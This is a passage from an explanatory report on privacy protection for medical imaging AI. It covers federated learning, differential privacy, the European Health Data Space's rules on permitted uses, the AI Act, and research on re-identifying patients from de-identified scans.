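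*How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines these options in 28 recommendations for research environments. It sorts projects into tiers by how likely an attack is and how sensitive the leaked data would be, so a small model on common conditions gets lighter checks than a large one on a rare disease.

### Federated learning, round by round

A secure processing environment usually requires someone to collect the images in one place first. Federated learning avoids this. Hospitals keep their images and exchange only model updates, in repeated rounds:

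1. A central server sends the current model to every hospital.
2. Each hospital trains it for a short while on its own images, which changes the weights.
3. Each hospital sends back the changed weights, or just the changes.
4. The server averages them, usually giving hospitals with more images more influence, and sends out the new model.

A single weight in the model might start at 0.50. Hospital A, with 10,000 images, moves it to 0.62. Hospital B, with 5,000, moves it to 0.53, and hospital C, with 1,000, moves it to 0.30. The server averages these values, weighted by number of images, and the result, 0.572, becomes the starting point for the next round. The server does the same for every other weight. For a model with 50 million weights, each hospital sends about 200 megabytes per round.

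An update reveals much less than a folder of X-rays, but it is calculated directly from the images. In the simplest network, one unit multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant called the bias. When it trains on one image, each weight changes in proportion to its pixel's value times the model's error, and the bias changes in proportion to the error alone. Anyone who sees both changes can divide the weight's change by the bias's change to get the pixel's value. If the bias changes by 0.01 and three weights change by 2.0, 0.5 and 1.2, the pixels were 200, 50 and 120.

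Real networks have many layers, and a hospital normally trains on many images before sending an update, so simple division does not work. An attacker can still search for images that would have produced the same update. Brännvall and colleagues cite attacks in which a server that saw each participant's updates reconstructed training inputs, and other attacks that revealed whether a record was in the training set.

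Secure aggregation prevents the server from seeing any single hospital's update. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. In the example above, the changes were +0.12, +0.03 and −0.20. With pairwise numbers of 5.1, 2.4 and 8.3, the server might receive 2.82, 3.23 and −6.10. Each of these is meaningless alone, but they add up to −0.05, the same total as the real changes. Hospitals apply the weighting for size before they add the random numbers. *Federated learning for privacy-preserving ophthalmic artificial intelligence*, a 2026 review, describes the technique as a practical baseline for real deployments.

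Combining updates into a total protects them less when few hospitals take part. If there are only two, each can subtract its own update from the total and get the other's. The Swedish data protection authority examined a project with two healthcare providers in its regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial. It concluded that the providers might gain access to each other's personal data, because each would hold both the joint model and its own training data. The authority added that this conclusion didn't apply to every form of federated learning.

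### What federated imaging has achieved

*Benchmark Evaluation of Federated Learning on Multi-organ Images* (2026) recounts that by the early 2020s researchers had used federated learning to classify children's chest X-rays, outline glioblastoma (a rare brain tumour) and predict how breast cancers would respond to chemotherapy. The results were often close to those from training on pooled data. But *Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving Medical AI* (2026) reports that most of the work has been simulated, with one team splitting a dataset into pretend hospitals on its own computers. A simulation can show that the averaging works, but not whether the IT departments of real hospitals would allow it to run.

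A recent project ran between real institutions in Utrecht and Heidelberg, which trained a model to outline healthy organs on scans of children who needed radiotherapy to the upper abdomen. Few children need this treatment, so one centre alone has little data to train on. According to *Overcoming data scarcity through multi-center federated learning for organs-at-risk segmentation* (2026), firewalls stopped the two sites from communicating directly, so Heidelberg had to upload its model weights to a cloud storage service. A program in Utrecht collected them, passed them to the server and put the new model back for Heidelberg to download. The method worked across a border without moving any scans, but with only two participants, secure aggregation would have added little protection.

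Adding participants mainly helps a model perform better at unfamiliar hospitals. *Federated Continual Learning for Privacy-Preserving Hospital Imaging Classification* (2026) reports a study of over 610,000 chest X-rays from five datasets on three continents, in which federated training gave better results than single-site training on images from outside the training sites. Differences in scanners, patients and labelling habits between hospitals also make training harder, because they pull the model's weights in different directions.

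Even with federated learning, the finished model may reveal as much about its training patients as one trained on pooled images.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a trained model. It applies to the training procedure, which must involve some randomness. Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2025) give the standard definition in *Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine*. Let M be the procedure, and let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ in one entry. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every set O of possible results,

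Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

So training must be nearly as likely to produce any given model without Mrs Marlow's X-ray as with it. The parameter ε (epsilon) limits how far the two chances may differ, and a smaller ε gives stronger protection. δ (delta) allows a small probability that this limit fails, possibly completely. Researchers usually set δ below one divided by the number of records.

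With δ ignored, the definition puts a cap on what an attacker can learn. By Bayes' rule, the attacker's odds that Mrs Marlow was in the training set, after seeing the model, equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the ratio of the two probabilities. That ratio is at most e^ε. An attacker who starts with a belief p can therefore end with at most

p × e^ε / (p × e^ε + 1 − p)

For someone who starts at 50%, this simplifies to e^ε / (1 + e^ε). With ε = 1, that is 2.718 / 3.718, or about 73%.

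| ε | Odds grow at most by | Cap from a 50% belief | Cap from a 1% belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20 times | 95.3% | 16.9% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 99.97% | 96.8% |

At ε = 8 the guarantee rules out very little. Brännvall and colleagues cite guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, which considers values below 1 reasonable. According to the guidance, developers often set ε somewhere from 1 to 20, but the higher settings don't always protect people in practice. Brännvall and colleagues know of no data protection authority that has set a value.

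However, the cap is a worst-case limit that holds even against an attacker who knows everyone else's data and watches every step of training. Attacks on a finished model are usually much less successful, so a model trained with ε = 8 may be quite hard to attack. But the proof no longer shows this, and its developers have to rely on the kind of testing described above.

### Clipping, noise and the privacy budget

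Ordinary training shows the model a small batch of images, calculates how the weights should change to reduce the error on each one, and applies the average change. The private version, DP-SGD, alters this process in two places.

First, the software clips each image's contribution. The change proposed for one image is a list of numbers, g, with an overall size ‖g‖. The software picks a maximum size C and multiplies g by min(1, C/‖g‖). With C = 1, a change of size 0.4 stays as it is and a change of size 5 shrinks to 1. Without clipping, an unusual image, such as an X-ray showing a rare implant, would change the weights a lot and leave a detectable trace in them.

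The software then sums the clipped changes and adds random noise in proportion to C. Since no image can move the total by more than C, the noise can hide whether any one image was in the batch. The software divides the noisy total by the batch size and uses the result to update the weights.

Each training step reveals a little about the images, and these losses add up. If every step had ε = 0.01, simple addition would give a total of 1 after 100 steps, and real training takes thousands. Developers therefore use an accounting method that proves a smaller upper limit on the total, partly because each image appears in only some of the batches. They set a maximum total, called the privacy budget, before training and stop when they reach it. The noise reduces accuracy, and a smaller budget requires more noise, fewer steps or both.

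### One image or one patient

The definition refers to datasets that differ in "one entry", and in most imaging studies an entry is an image. A patient with several images gets less protection than the stated ε suggests, because the limit grows with each one. A patient in intensive care may have twenty X-rays. If ε is 1 per image, even four X-rays give a limit of 4, which raises the cap from 73% to 98%.

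Public datasets often contain several images of the same patient. ChestX-ray14, a widely used American collection, has 112,120 X-rays of 30,805 patients, or 3.6 each on average. To protect patients instead of images, the software has to group all of a patient's images, clip them as a single contribution and include or exclude them from a batch together. This requires a record of which images belong to the same person, which de-identification can remove. The Vietnamese collection VinDr-CXR has no patient codes, so nobody can train on it with a guarantee per patient.

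### The cost in accuracy

Earlier results varied a great deal. Mohammadi and colleagues reviewed 74 studies published up to March 2025. In one, a CT classifier scored 99.7% without differential privacy, 99.3% at ε = 8 and 92% at ε = 0.5. In another, accuracy on photographs of skin lesions fell from 69.1% to 61.2% at ε = 10 and 43% at ε = 3. A study of lung cancer slides reported 78% at ε = 10 but 81% at the stricter ε = 2.9. Stricter privacy should not improve results, which suggests that some of these differences are due to chance. Few of the studies reported results for different groups of patients.

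In the largest recent comparison, *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026) trained chest X-ray classifiers on 591,884 images from five datasets. They scored the models by AUROC, the percentage chance that a model ranks a random image with a finding above a random image without it, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Developers usually adapt a model that someone else has trained on other images, rather than start from random weights. The researchers compared five sets of starting weights.

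The table gives averages over the five datasets. The "worst group" is whichever sex or age band had the lowest score.

| Starting weights | No privacy | ε up to 1 | Worst group, ε up to 1 | Worst group's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.9 | 52.1 | 49.8 | 11.4 |
| Everyday photographs with labels | 84.6 | 66.8 | 61.3 | 17.7 |
| Web images without labels | 85.7 | 73.2 | 66.3 | 15.6 |
| Chest X-rays | 87.1 | 82.1 | 78.2 | 5.9 |
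| Chest X-rays, trained privately | 84.4 | 77.2 | 69.7 | 9.3 |

A model that has already learned to read chest X-rays needs only small changes to suit a new hospital, and noise disturbs small changes less. With such a model as the starting point, the strict privacy budget lowered performance by five points instead of 18. At the team's chosen decision thresholds, the model would miss about 221 of every 1,000 images with a finding instead of 190, and raise about 279 false alarms per 1,000 images without it instead of 219. Many radiologists would consider that a serious loss.

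Loosening the budget hardly helped, as the same model averaged 83.0 at ε up to 9, less than one point better than at ε = 1. So a team with a good starting model gains very little by choosing a weak guarantee. It can do better by training fewer weights. A method called LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small additions to them, roughly halved the loss at the strict budget on the two datasets where it was tested.

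The guarantee in the fourth row covers only the new hospital's images. The starting model had learned from 153,255 X-rays of American patients without any privacy protection. In the fifth row the first stage is private as well, and the result is about five points lower, even though that stage's ε of 7.93 is already in the range where the formal cap is close to certainty. All the figures are also per image. For chest X-rays, then, strict protection of each image lowers the result by a few points if other patients' images are used without it, and nobody in this comparison measured the effect of strict protection for every patient.

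Small groups tend to lose the most accuracy. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) explains that the noise is the same size for every group, but a small group contributes less signal. Clipping makes this worse when the group's images are unusual, because it limits the influence of those images on training.

In the X-ray comparison, models performed worst on patients aged 70 and over in 20 of 25 combinations of dataset and starting weights. Group size is probably not the whole explanation, since the median age in one of the datasets was 68. Adding privacy protection widened the gap between the best and worst age bands only from 3.9 to 4.4 points for the model that started from chest X-rays, and from 5.0 to 6.2 for the one that started from web images. The gap narrowed slightly for the model that started from everyday photographs, but only because it got worse for everyone,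 which is why Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues recommend reporting the worst group's score alongside the gap. They could not test race or ethnicity, because their versions of the datasets did not include them.

### Objections and replies

Critics say that secure processing environments and federated learning are expensive. Users of an open archive pay for their own computers, whereas a secure processing environment has to provide computing for everyone, and the European Health Data Space allows fees for access. With federated learning, hospitals have to pay for suitable hardware and the staff to run it. The EU is funding supercomputing centres called AI factories, some of which plan to support sensitive health data, and supporters hope that these will provide the missing computing capacity. Each centre would first have to show that it has the necessary controls.

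A second complaint is that science slows down. If neither the images nor the model can leave, an outsider can't repeat the result, and the developers of SACRO-ML treat this as a serious fault in the present rules. Another team can apply for access to the same environment and rerun the code, but needing a permit instead of a download will deter casual checks.

Strict rules can also work against each other. UK LLC bans researchers from bringing in pretrained models and from taking models out. But pretrained weights made strict differential privacy practical for chest X-rays, so the first ban blocks the best method of making a model safe to release. UK LLC says it will probably widen what researchers can bring in as it understands the risks better.

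Hospitals have adopted little of this so far. *Secondary use under the European Health Data Space* (2025), based on interviews with 16 experts, describes the use of privacy technologies in shared European data systems as "largely theoretical". *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* calls the checking of models a specialist activity. Supporters answer that the law will speed up adoption, because European health data bodies will have to use secure processing environments and make sure that only non-personal data leave them. They have a good point about the environments, but the regulation doesn't oblige anyone to use federated learning, and there is no agreed level of risk at which a checker should approve a model for release.

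The hardest objection is that differential privacy limits what the model reveals about the patients whose images it was trained on, but not what it predicts about other people, such as insurance applicants.

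## The case for regulating what images and models may be used for

A diagnostic model is useful because the patterns it learned from some patients hold for others. A doctor can use a model trained on a million anonymous chest X-rays to see that a new patient probably has emphysema, and treat her. A life insurer could run the same model on an X-ray she sent in with her application and turn her down because of the result. This could happen even if every safeguard described so far worked and nobody identified any patient in the training set.

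Cleaning the images more thoroughly can't stop an insurer from using the model to set prices, since the insurer relies on the same signs of disease as the doctor. Removing those signs from the training images would make the model useless to both. Differential privacy doesn't help either, because the insurer would base prices on what many patients have in common. The two uses differ only in what the doctor and the insurer decide with the result, so people who want the law to govern purposes conclude that it must limit those decisions.

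They also point out that people who never shared their data can be harmed. Suppose a lender learns from an anonymous regional dataset that lung disease is common in a former mining town, and charges higher interest to everyone there. That includes a woman who refused to let the hospital share her scans. Her refusal kept her record private, but the lender could still learn about the town from her neighbours' records.

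Insurance law already contains a limit of this kind. Women live longer than men on average, and insurers used to charge them less for life cover and pay them smaller pensions for the same money. In *Test-Achats* (2011) the EU Court of Justice struck down the exemption that allowed this, and since 21 December 2012 insurers have had to ignore sex when they price new contracts. The court ruled out this use of the statistics even though they were sound and revealed no one's private information.

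Checking what images are used for is harder than checking that a header field is empty, though. One option is to require people to declare their purpose, and have an official review it, before they see any data.

### The European Health Data Space, step by step

The European Health Data Space is the most detailed attempt to regulate by law what health data may be used for. The regulation requires hospitals and other holders of health data to supply it for approved secondary uses and forbids other secondary uses. It is in force, according to EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2025/327* (2025), but its rules on secondary use don't apply yet. The dates below come from EU Monitor's *Regulation 2025/327* (2025) and the articles reproduced in its *Legal provisions of COM(2022)197* (2025).

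| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 25 March 2025 | The regulation enters into force |
| 26 March 2027 | General start date; member states must have appointed their health data access bodies |
| 26 March 2029 | The chapter on secondary use applies, including permits, Articles 53 and 54 and the opt-out in Article 71 |
| 26 March 2031 | The duty to supply data extends to genetic and other molecular data, clinical trials, research cohorts, and social, environmental and behavioural factors |
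| 26 March 2035 | Countries outside the EU can join the cross-border network |

Nobody can get a permit under the regulation before spring 2029. For two years after that, hospitals will have to supply X-rays from patient records but not the social data researchers would need to check whether a model works worse for poorer patients.

Take the university team that wants 200,000 chest X-rays to train a model for collapsed lungs. It would go through the following steps.

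1. **Application.** The team applies to a health data access body, the public authority that each member state appoints for this work. It names everyone who would see the images and describes the purpose, the expected benefit, the data it needs and its safeguards against misuse. If it wants pseudonymised images, it has to explain why anonymised ones won't do.
2. **Assessment.** The body checks that the purpose is on the list in Article 53, that the team needs all the data it has asked for, and that it has the right expertise. The body must refuse an application that fails any requirement. It publishes applications when they arrive and decisions within 30 working days, with reasons for refusals.
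3. **Permit.** The permit sets out the data, the purpose, the people allowed in and the fees. It lasts for up to ten years, and the team can extend it once for up to ten more.
4. **Delivery.** The body requests the images from the hospitals and puts them into a secure processing environment.
5. **Results.** The team can take out only non-personal data and must publish its results within 18 months of finishing. If it comes across something important about a patient's health, it has to tell the body, which passes the news to the hospital.

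The access body has three months to decide on an application, the hospital has three months to deliver the data, and the body then has two months to give access. A straightforward application would take up to eight months, or 14 if both the body and the hospital use their three-month extensions, and the body can set a longer time for the last stage. Member states can also let a hospital with its own secure processing environment become a "trusted health data holder". The hospital then assesses applications for its own data and proposes a decision, which the access body can reject.

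### The six allowed purposes

Article 53 allows access for:

- (a) public and occupational health, such as tracking epidemics or checking the safety of devices;
- (b) policymaking and regulation in health and care;
- (c) official statistics;
- (d) teaching in health and care, at vocational or higher level;
- (e) scientific research related to health or care, which can include training and testing algorithms;
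- (f) improving care and treatment with the help of other patients' data.

Only public bodies, and contractors working for them, can use (a) to (c). A company or university that wants to build a diagnostic model would normally apply under (e).

*D5.2 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on minimum categories and limitations* (Andacheh, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2026), from the TEHDAS2 project, gives advice on how to read these articles. The project's steering group accepted the guideline on 24 March 2026. It is expert opinion, is not binding and doesn't represent the Commission's position.

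The final regulation no longer lists AI as a separate purpose, so Andacheh and colleagues conclude that training a model is not enough to qualify. The training must be part of genuine research, and an applicant can support that claim with a study protocol, ethics approval or a competitive grant. A commercial motive does not disqualify a project. They call a project borderline if it mainly trains an existing system further and adds little new knowledge, which describes a lot of commercial AI development. They also admit that it is unclear how far an official can judge whether a project is scientific without judging how good the science is.

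A developer whose model is already in hospitals may have an easier route. In an example from Andacheh and colleagues, a developer builds a prognostic tool with research data under (e) and later updates it with newer patient data under (f), because the update improves care.

### The prohibited uses, and how TEHDAS2 reads them

Article 54 prohibits people from seeking or processing data under a permit in order to:

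- make decisions that harm a person or group on the basis of their health data, if the effects are legal, social, economic or similarly serious;
- decide on job offers, give people worse terms for goods or services, shut them out of insurance or credit, change their premiums or loan conditions, or otherwise discriminate against them on the basis of the data;
- advertise or market anything;
- develop harmful products or services, such as tobacco, weapons or anything designed to be addictive;
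- do anything that conflicts with ethical provisions in national law.

Andacheh and colleagues explain that because Article 53 lists every permitted use, a use missing from that list is forbidden even if it is not among the examples of prohibited uses in Article 54.

Article 54 bans using permit data to make detrimental decisions about people, even when no software is involved in the decision. The regulation's preamble gives higher insurance premiums as an example, along with harmful decisions about jobs, pensions and mortgages. Article 22 of the GDPR is narrower because it restricts only decisions based solely on automated processing. An insurer that used permit data to refuse people might escape Article 22 by having a clerk confirm every refusal, but it would still break Article 54.

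**Discrimination** is harder to pin down because the regulation doesn't define it. Andacheh and colleagues think it most reasonable to use the meaning in EU equality law, which covers both direct discrimination, such as refusing disabled applicants, and indirect discrimination, where a seemingly neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Indirect discrimination matters a great deal for diagnostic models because a lung score that never uses age as an input could still raise premiums mainly for older people.

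This reading may also leave out ordinary illness. The grounds in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights include disability and genetic features but don't mention illness, so someone refused a service because of an old pneumonia might not count as a victim of discrimination. The Commission told the project to look at whether the treatment is "on the basis of the health data obtained", which sounds wider. The omission matters less for insurance and credit, because Article 54 names them. Andacheh and colleagues say that access bodies need more guidance on this.

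Andacheh and colleagues list several warning signs in applications, including risk scores with consequences for individuals, automated profiling for health insurance, and AI that makes binding clinical decisions without human oversight. Their examples of risk scores include automated triage, but triage is also a legitimate use of chest X-ray models. For example, a hospital may want software to move a suspected collapsed lung to the top of the radiologist's queue. An official who sees the word "triage" should therefore ask what happens to the patients at the bottom of the queue before deciding. Applications with no warning sign are harder to judge. Andacheh and colleagues expect few applicants to state a forbidden purpose and suggest making them sign a binding declaration.

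The ban on marketing is the clearest example of regulating what data are used for. A drug company may not use hospital prescription data to find and target doctors who rarely prescribe its product, but it may be able to use the same data to study how treatment varies, in order to develop a better medicine. According to Andacheh and colleagues, the ban applies even if the data are anonymised or aggregated. They make a similar distinction between an online casino that models addictive behaviour to keep people playing and a company that models it to develop a regulated treatment for gambling addiction.

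An access body can revoke the permit of a user who breaks these rules and exclude that user from the system for up to five years. It can also fine the user up to €20 million or, for a company, 4% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. The same maximum applies to re-identifying patients and to taking personal data out of the secure processing environment.

### Who should decide

The traditional answer is that each patient should decide, by giving or refusing consent. Consent respects people who object to commercial research or want to be asked. But to get consent for 200,000 old X-rays, a hospital would have to trace patients who have moved or died. Those who reply may differ in age or health from those who don't, and a model trained on their X-rays could work less well for everyone else. Consent also can't protect the residents of the mining town, because each resident decides only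 about her own scan.

Article 71 of the European regulation instead lets patients opt out of secondary use at any time, without giving a reason, and change their minds later. The opt-out applies only to permits that the access body approves afterwards. If Mrs Marlow, the invented patient from the chest X-ray example, opted out in June 2030, a team with a permit from May 2030 could go on using her image until 2040. Member states may also let public bodies use the data of people who have opted out, for purposes such as public health or important research, if those bodies can't get equivalent data in time by other means.

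The opt-out also works only if someone can find the patient's data. A hospital that no longer needs to know whose images it holds doesn't have to keep identifying information just to honour refusals. Thorough de-identification protects patients from exposure, but it can therefore leave them unable to withdraw.

An access committee can consider a whole project when deciding whether to approve it. Many hospitals have one, and the European access bodies will do similar work nationally. Of the arrangements discussed here, only a committee can turn down a project because of how it would affect people who aren't in the data. Whether it will do so depends on its members. The regulation requires access bodies to cooperate with patient representatives but doesn't give those representatives a vote, and an ethics review is compulsory only where national law requires it.

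Some people think that clinical images are a shared resource, so neither the patient nor the hospital should have the final say over their use. A scan has served its original purpose once the doctor has read it. Today's patients benefit from what doctors learned from earlier ones, so it seems fair to ask them to help the next generation in the same way. On this view, a hospital has no right to sell one company exclusive access, and whoever gets the images owes the public something in return. The European regulation partly reflects this view by obliging hospitals to supply data. In *Reuse of health data*, the European Commission lists better care and research on rare diseases among the benefits. It also lists a boost to the "health data economy", which is a less obvious reason for patients to feel obliged to share their images.

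Critics reply that confidentiality suffers. A patient tells a radiographer about a past injury because she expects it to stay within her care, and strangers are still using what she said even if a code replaces her name. If patients stop trusting that what they say will stay private, some will say less or avoid the scan. Some of this distrust showed in England in 2021, when the government planned to collect family doctors' records centrally. More than a million people opted out that summer, and the government put the plan on hold.

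Rules about permitted uses address only part of this criticism. Under such rules, a patient can be assured that no insurer will get her data through the permit system, but an official still decides which research is acceptable. Patients will have more reason to trust that assurance if they can look up who used the data and what resulted, and access bodies will have to publish both.

### Data use agreements and model licences

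The European regulation doesn't cover access that organisations arrange by private contract. A European hospital could still make a deal like I-MED's, and the limits on use would then have to come from the contract and general data protection law.

American hospitals have long relied on such contracts. HIPAA lets them share a "limited data set", which keeps details such as exam dates and postcodes, for research, public health or healthcare operations. The recipient must sign a data use agreement in which it promises, among other things, to "not identify the information or contact the individuals", to report any use the agreement doesn't allow, and to hold its subcontractors to the same terms.

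Research archives also restrict how their data may be used. PhysioNet, which distributes a large set of chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, makes users agree not to try to identify any person or institution in its restricted data and not to share their access. Users must report any identifying details they come across, and they may use the data only for lawful scientific research. Stanford University's agreement for its CheXpert collection of chest X-rays allows only non-commercial research. An insurer that trained a pricing model on either collection would breach the agreement, even if it never tried to identify the patients.

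Developers can attach similar limits to a finished model. The image generator Stable Diffusion came out in 2022 under the CreativeML OpenRAIL-M licence, which forbids fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights and uses that discriminate on legally protected characteristics. Anyone who passes on the model, or a new model built from it, must impose the same restrictions on the next user. The licence also forbids using the model to interpret medical results. This keeps an unsuitable program away from patients, but it would also stop a hospital from interpreting results with a version it had carefully adapted and tested.

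Contracts have one weakness in common. Only the parties can normally enforce them, and the patient whose insurance application fails is not a party.

### The EU's AI Act

Laws that bind the user apply regardless of how the developer got the training data. The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. It bans some uses and sets conditions on others.

Article 5(1)(g) of the EU AI Act bans systems that sort individuals by their biometric data to work out certain sensitive facts about them, namely race, religion or philosophy, politics, whether they belong to a trade union, and their sex life or orientation. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the 2026 amendments left it unchanged. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, it applies only if a system meets all five of its conditions. One is that the system must categorise individuals,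 so estimates for a whole group are allowed. The ban also exempts the labelling of lawfully acquired biometric datasets. The Commission's guidelines give the example of sorting patients' images by skin or eye colour where this matters for diagnosis.

The ban would rarely apply to a diagnostic model, because health, age, sex and disability are not on its list. It also covers only systems designed to infer something on that list, so it does not cover a model that picks up signs of race while looking for pneumonia. It might apply to software built to sort X-rays by race, if a chest X-ray counts as biometric data. The Act's definition covers personal data produced by technical processing of physical characteristics, which could include an X-ray, but the guidelines' examples are mostly faces, voices and tattoos.

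The Act instead classes the use of health predictions against people as high-risk. Annex III, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists AI used to assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance, select job applicants, or decide who gets public benefits. It also lists AI used to sort people by other sensitive characteristics inferred from biometric data. EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, confirms that AI for pricing life and health insurance is high-risk under the Act.

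High-risk systems remain legal. The provider must manage risks, check its training data, keep documentation and make human oversight possible. An insurer must assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before using such a system, but it may still charge sick people more where national law allows it.

The 2026 amendments postponed these duties, partly because the technical standards were late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

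It is also unsettled which insurance models the Act covers. This year the European Commission consulted on its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), which have a section on life and health insurance. Writing for the Actuarial Association of Europe, Hadjistyllis (2026) says in *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems* that the guidelines will decide whether pricing models in these fields fall under the Act. The consultation also dealt with the definition of an AI system, which matters because insurers have long priced policies with ordinary statistical formulas.

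The amendments also tied the Act's treatment of sensitive data more explicitly to the purpose of its use. In the text on EUR-Lex, a new Article 4a lets developers process data such as ethnicity or health status to find and correct bias if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They may not pass the data on and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. So a developer may record patients' ethnicity to check that a model works for all of them, while Article 5 bars anyone from building a system to infer race from a person's body.

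### Medical device rules

Device law also regulates by purpose. The EU's Medical Device Regulation defines a device's intended purpose as the use the manufacturer gives in the label, instructions, advertising and clinical evaluation. The manufacturer must show that the device is safe and works for that use, and anyone who changes the purpose of a device already on the market takes on the manufacturer's legal duties. The US Food and Drug Administration also reviews a device for the use its maker claims, but it doesn't regulate medical practice, so a doctor may use the device for something else.

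These rules protect patients from devices that don't work, but they offer little protection against an insurer that uses a model that works well to price policies, which is probably not a medical purpose.

The AI Act may do more here. Anyone who repurposes a system so that it becomes high-risk becomes its provider and takes on all a provider's duties. Under the 2026 amendments, the original developer must then help the new provider with documentation, known weaknesses and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Developers therefore have a reason to write limits on use into their terms, though the exemption applies whether or not anyone obeys those limits.

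### The United States and China

In the United States, the rules depend on who is using the model. A 2024 rule under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act covers hospitals, insurers and other health programmes that receive federal money. It forbids them to discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through "patient care decision support tools", which include both AI and paper charts. The rule also added a duty, starting in May 2025, to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use those characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. That search could miss a model whose only input is an X-ray, but the general ban would still apply to it.

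Outside patient care, the law protects people unevenly. The emphysema patient could buy an individual health plan at the normal price, because the Affordable Care Act doesn't let insurers refuse people or charge them more for being ill. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, an employer generally couldn't demand a chest X-ray before making her a job offer. A life insurer could usually ask for one and use the result in its decision. The federal law on genetic discrimination wouldn't help her, since it doesn't cover life insurance and a damaged lung on an X-ray isn't genetic information.

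China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, doesn't apply to anonymised information, which it defines as information that can't identify a person and can't be restored. Health data that don't meet this standard are sensitive, and an organisation that relies on consent to process them must get separate consent. Article 24 requires automated decisions to be transparent and fair, and prohibits unreasonable differences in the prices or other terms offered to individuals. This rule protects the person the decision is about, so it would cover an insurance applicant even if the model had been trained only on anonymised scans.

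In China, a study's purpose also matters when the data are anonymous. Under ethics measures that the National Health Commission and other authorities issued in 2023, a study that uses anonymised data can skip ethics review only if it harms nobody and involves no sensitive personal information or commercial interests. A university team could use that exemption to study anonymised X-rays, but a company building a diagnostic model for sale would need ethics review.

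## Can a de-identified scan be traced back to a patient?

Even a thoroughly de-identified scan shows the patient's ribs, skull or brain. Whether someone could trace the scan from that anatomy depends mostly on what other information they have.

### Linkage and re-identification

Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* that linkage and re-identification use the same matching step. The attacker compares the released scan with each scan in their own collection and picks the most similar. A correct match links two records of one person, and it also re-identifies the patient if the attacker's scan has a name attached.

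| What the attacker already holds | What they match it with | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of named people | A face rebuilt from a head scan | A name |
| A scan known to be Mrs Marlow's | Public scans | Which public records are hers |
| Another set of nameless scans | Public scans | That two records share a patient |
| Radiology reports without their images | Public X-rays | Which report goes with which X-ray |

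Linking two datasets can expose a patient even if no name turns up at first, because the combined details may be enough for a colleague to recognise the person. The European Data Protection Board's draft guidelines treat linkage as a problem in its own right. According to Bajar and colleagues, the guidelines' criteria are whether anyone could isolate a person's record, link it to other records or infer facts about the person.

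### Faces rebuilt from head scans

Software can rebuild a patient's face from a head scan because the scan records the skin as well as the brain. In 2019 a Mayo Clinic team led by Christopher Schwarz tested whether such a face is enough to identify someone. They photographed 84 volunteers with existing head MRI scans, then used face-recognition software to match the photographs with the rebuilt faces. The software ranked the correct person first for 70 of the 84 (83%).

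Eighty-four people is a small group to search. An attacker with a public scan and no idea whose it is would have to search thousands or millions of photographs, and some strangers might look more like the rebuilt face than the patient does. An attacker who already suspects that a certain colleague is in the dataset would find this much easier. The photographs don't have to come from a research team. Bajar and colleagues report that in 2023 Boutet and colleagues matched faces rebuilt from MRI scans against public photos.

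CT scans have the same problem. *Development of a defacing algorithm* (2025), a paper on sharing radiotherapy scans of head and neck cancer patients, reports that software found all 140 faces in the unaltered scans. Finding a face is only the step before recognising it, but face removal tries to block that step.

### Matching chest X-rays

A chest X-ray shows no face, but it is still quite distinctive. In *Deep learning-based patient re-identification...*, Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2022) tested whether a neural network could tell if two X-rays came from the same patient, using the 112,120 X-rays in ChestX-ray14. The network turns each X-ray into a list of 128 numbers and converts the differences between the two lists into a score from 0 to 1, where a score above 0.5 counts as the same patient. They trained it on 800,000 pairs, half showing the same patient and half showing two different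 patients, and tested it on 100,000 pairs from patients it had not seen.

The network judged 95.55% of the test pairs correctly, up from about 78% when it was trained on only 100,000 pairs. A version of the network recognised 97% of same-patient pairs taken less than a year apart, and still recognised 86% of those taken 12 years apart. New diseases in the later image had little effect. Heat maps showed that the lungs, ribs and collarbones influenced the result most, although the team suspected that traces of how the hospital had processed its images might also have helped.

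To put a name to a public X-ray in this way, an attacker first needs an X-ray of a known person. Packhäuser and colleagues suggest it could come from a stolen CD, an accidental release by a clinic or a breach at a hospital or insurer. The attacker could already ask a doctor to read that image, but a match would add the patient's other images in the collection and the data attached to them, which in ChestX-ray14 include age, sex and up to 14 kinds of finding. A later X-ray might show a mass that the attacker's image didn't.

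### How many strangers would match

Even at 95.55% accuracy, a search of a public archive could return many false matches, because it compares one patient's scan with those of many strangers. If the 4.45% error rate were also the false-match rate, searching 100,000 strangers' scans would produce about 4,450 false matches.

That figure is too high because the 4.45% combines two kinds of mistake. The network missed 3,566 of the 50,000 same-patient pairs (7.13%) and wrongly matched 889 of the 50,000 pairs from different people (1.78%). Only the 1.78% applies to strangers, and it gives about 1,780 false matches. If Mrs Marlow also had three X-rays in the archive, the network would find 2.8 of them on average, and fewer than one in 600 of the images it flagged would be hers.

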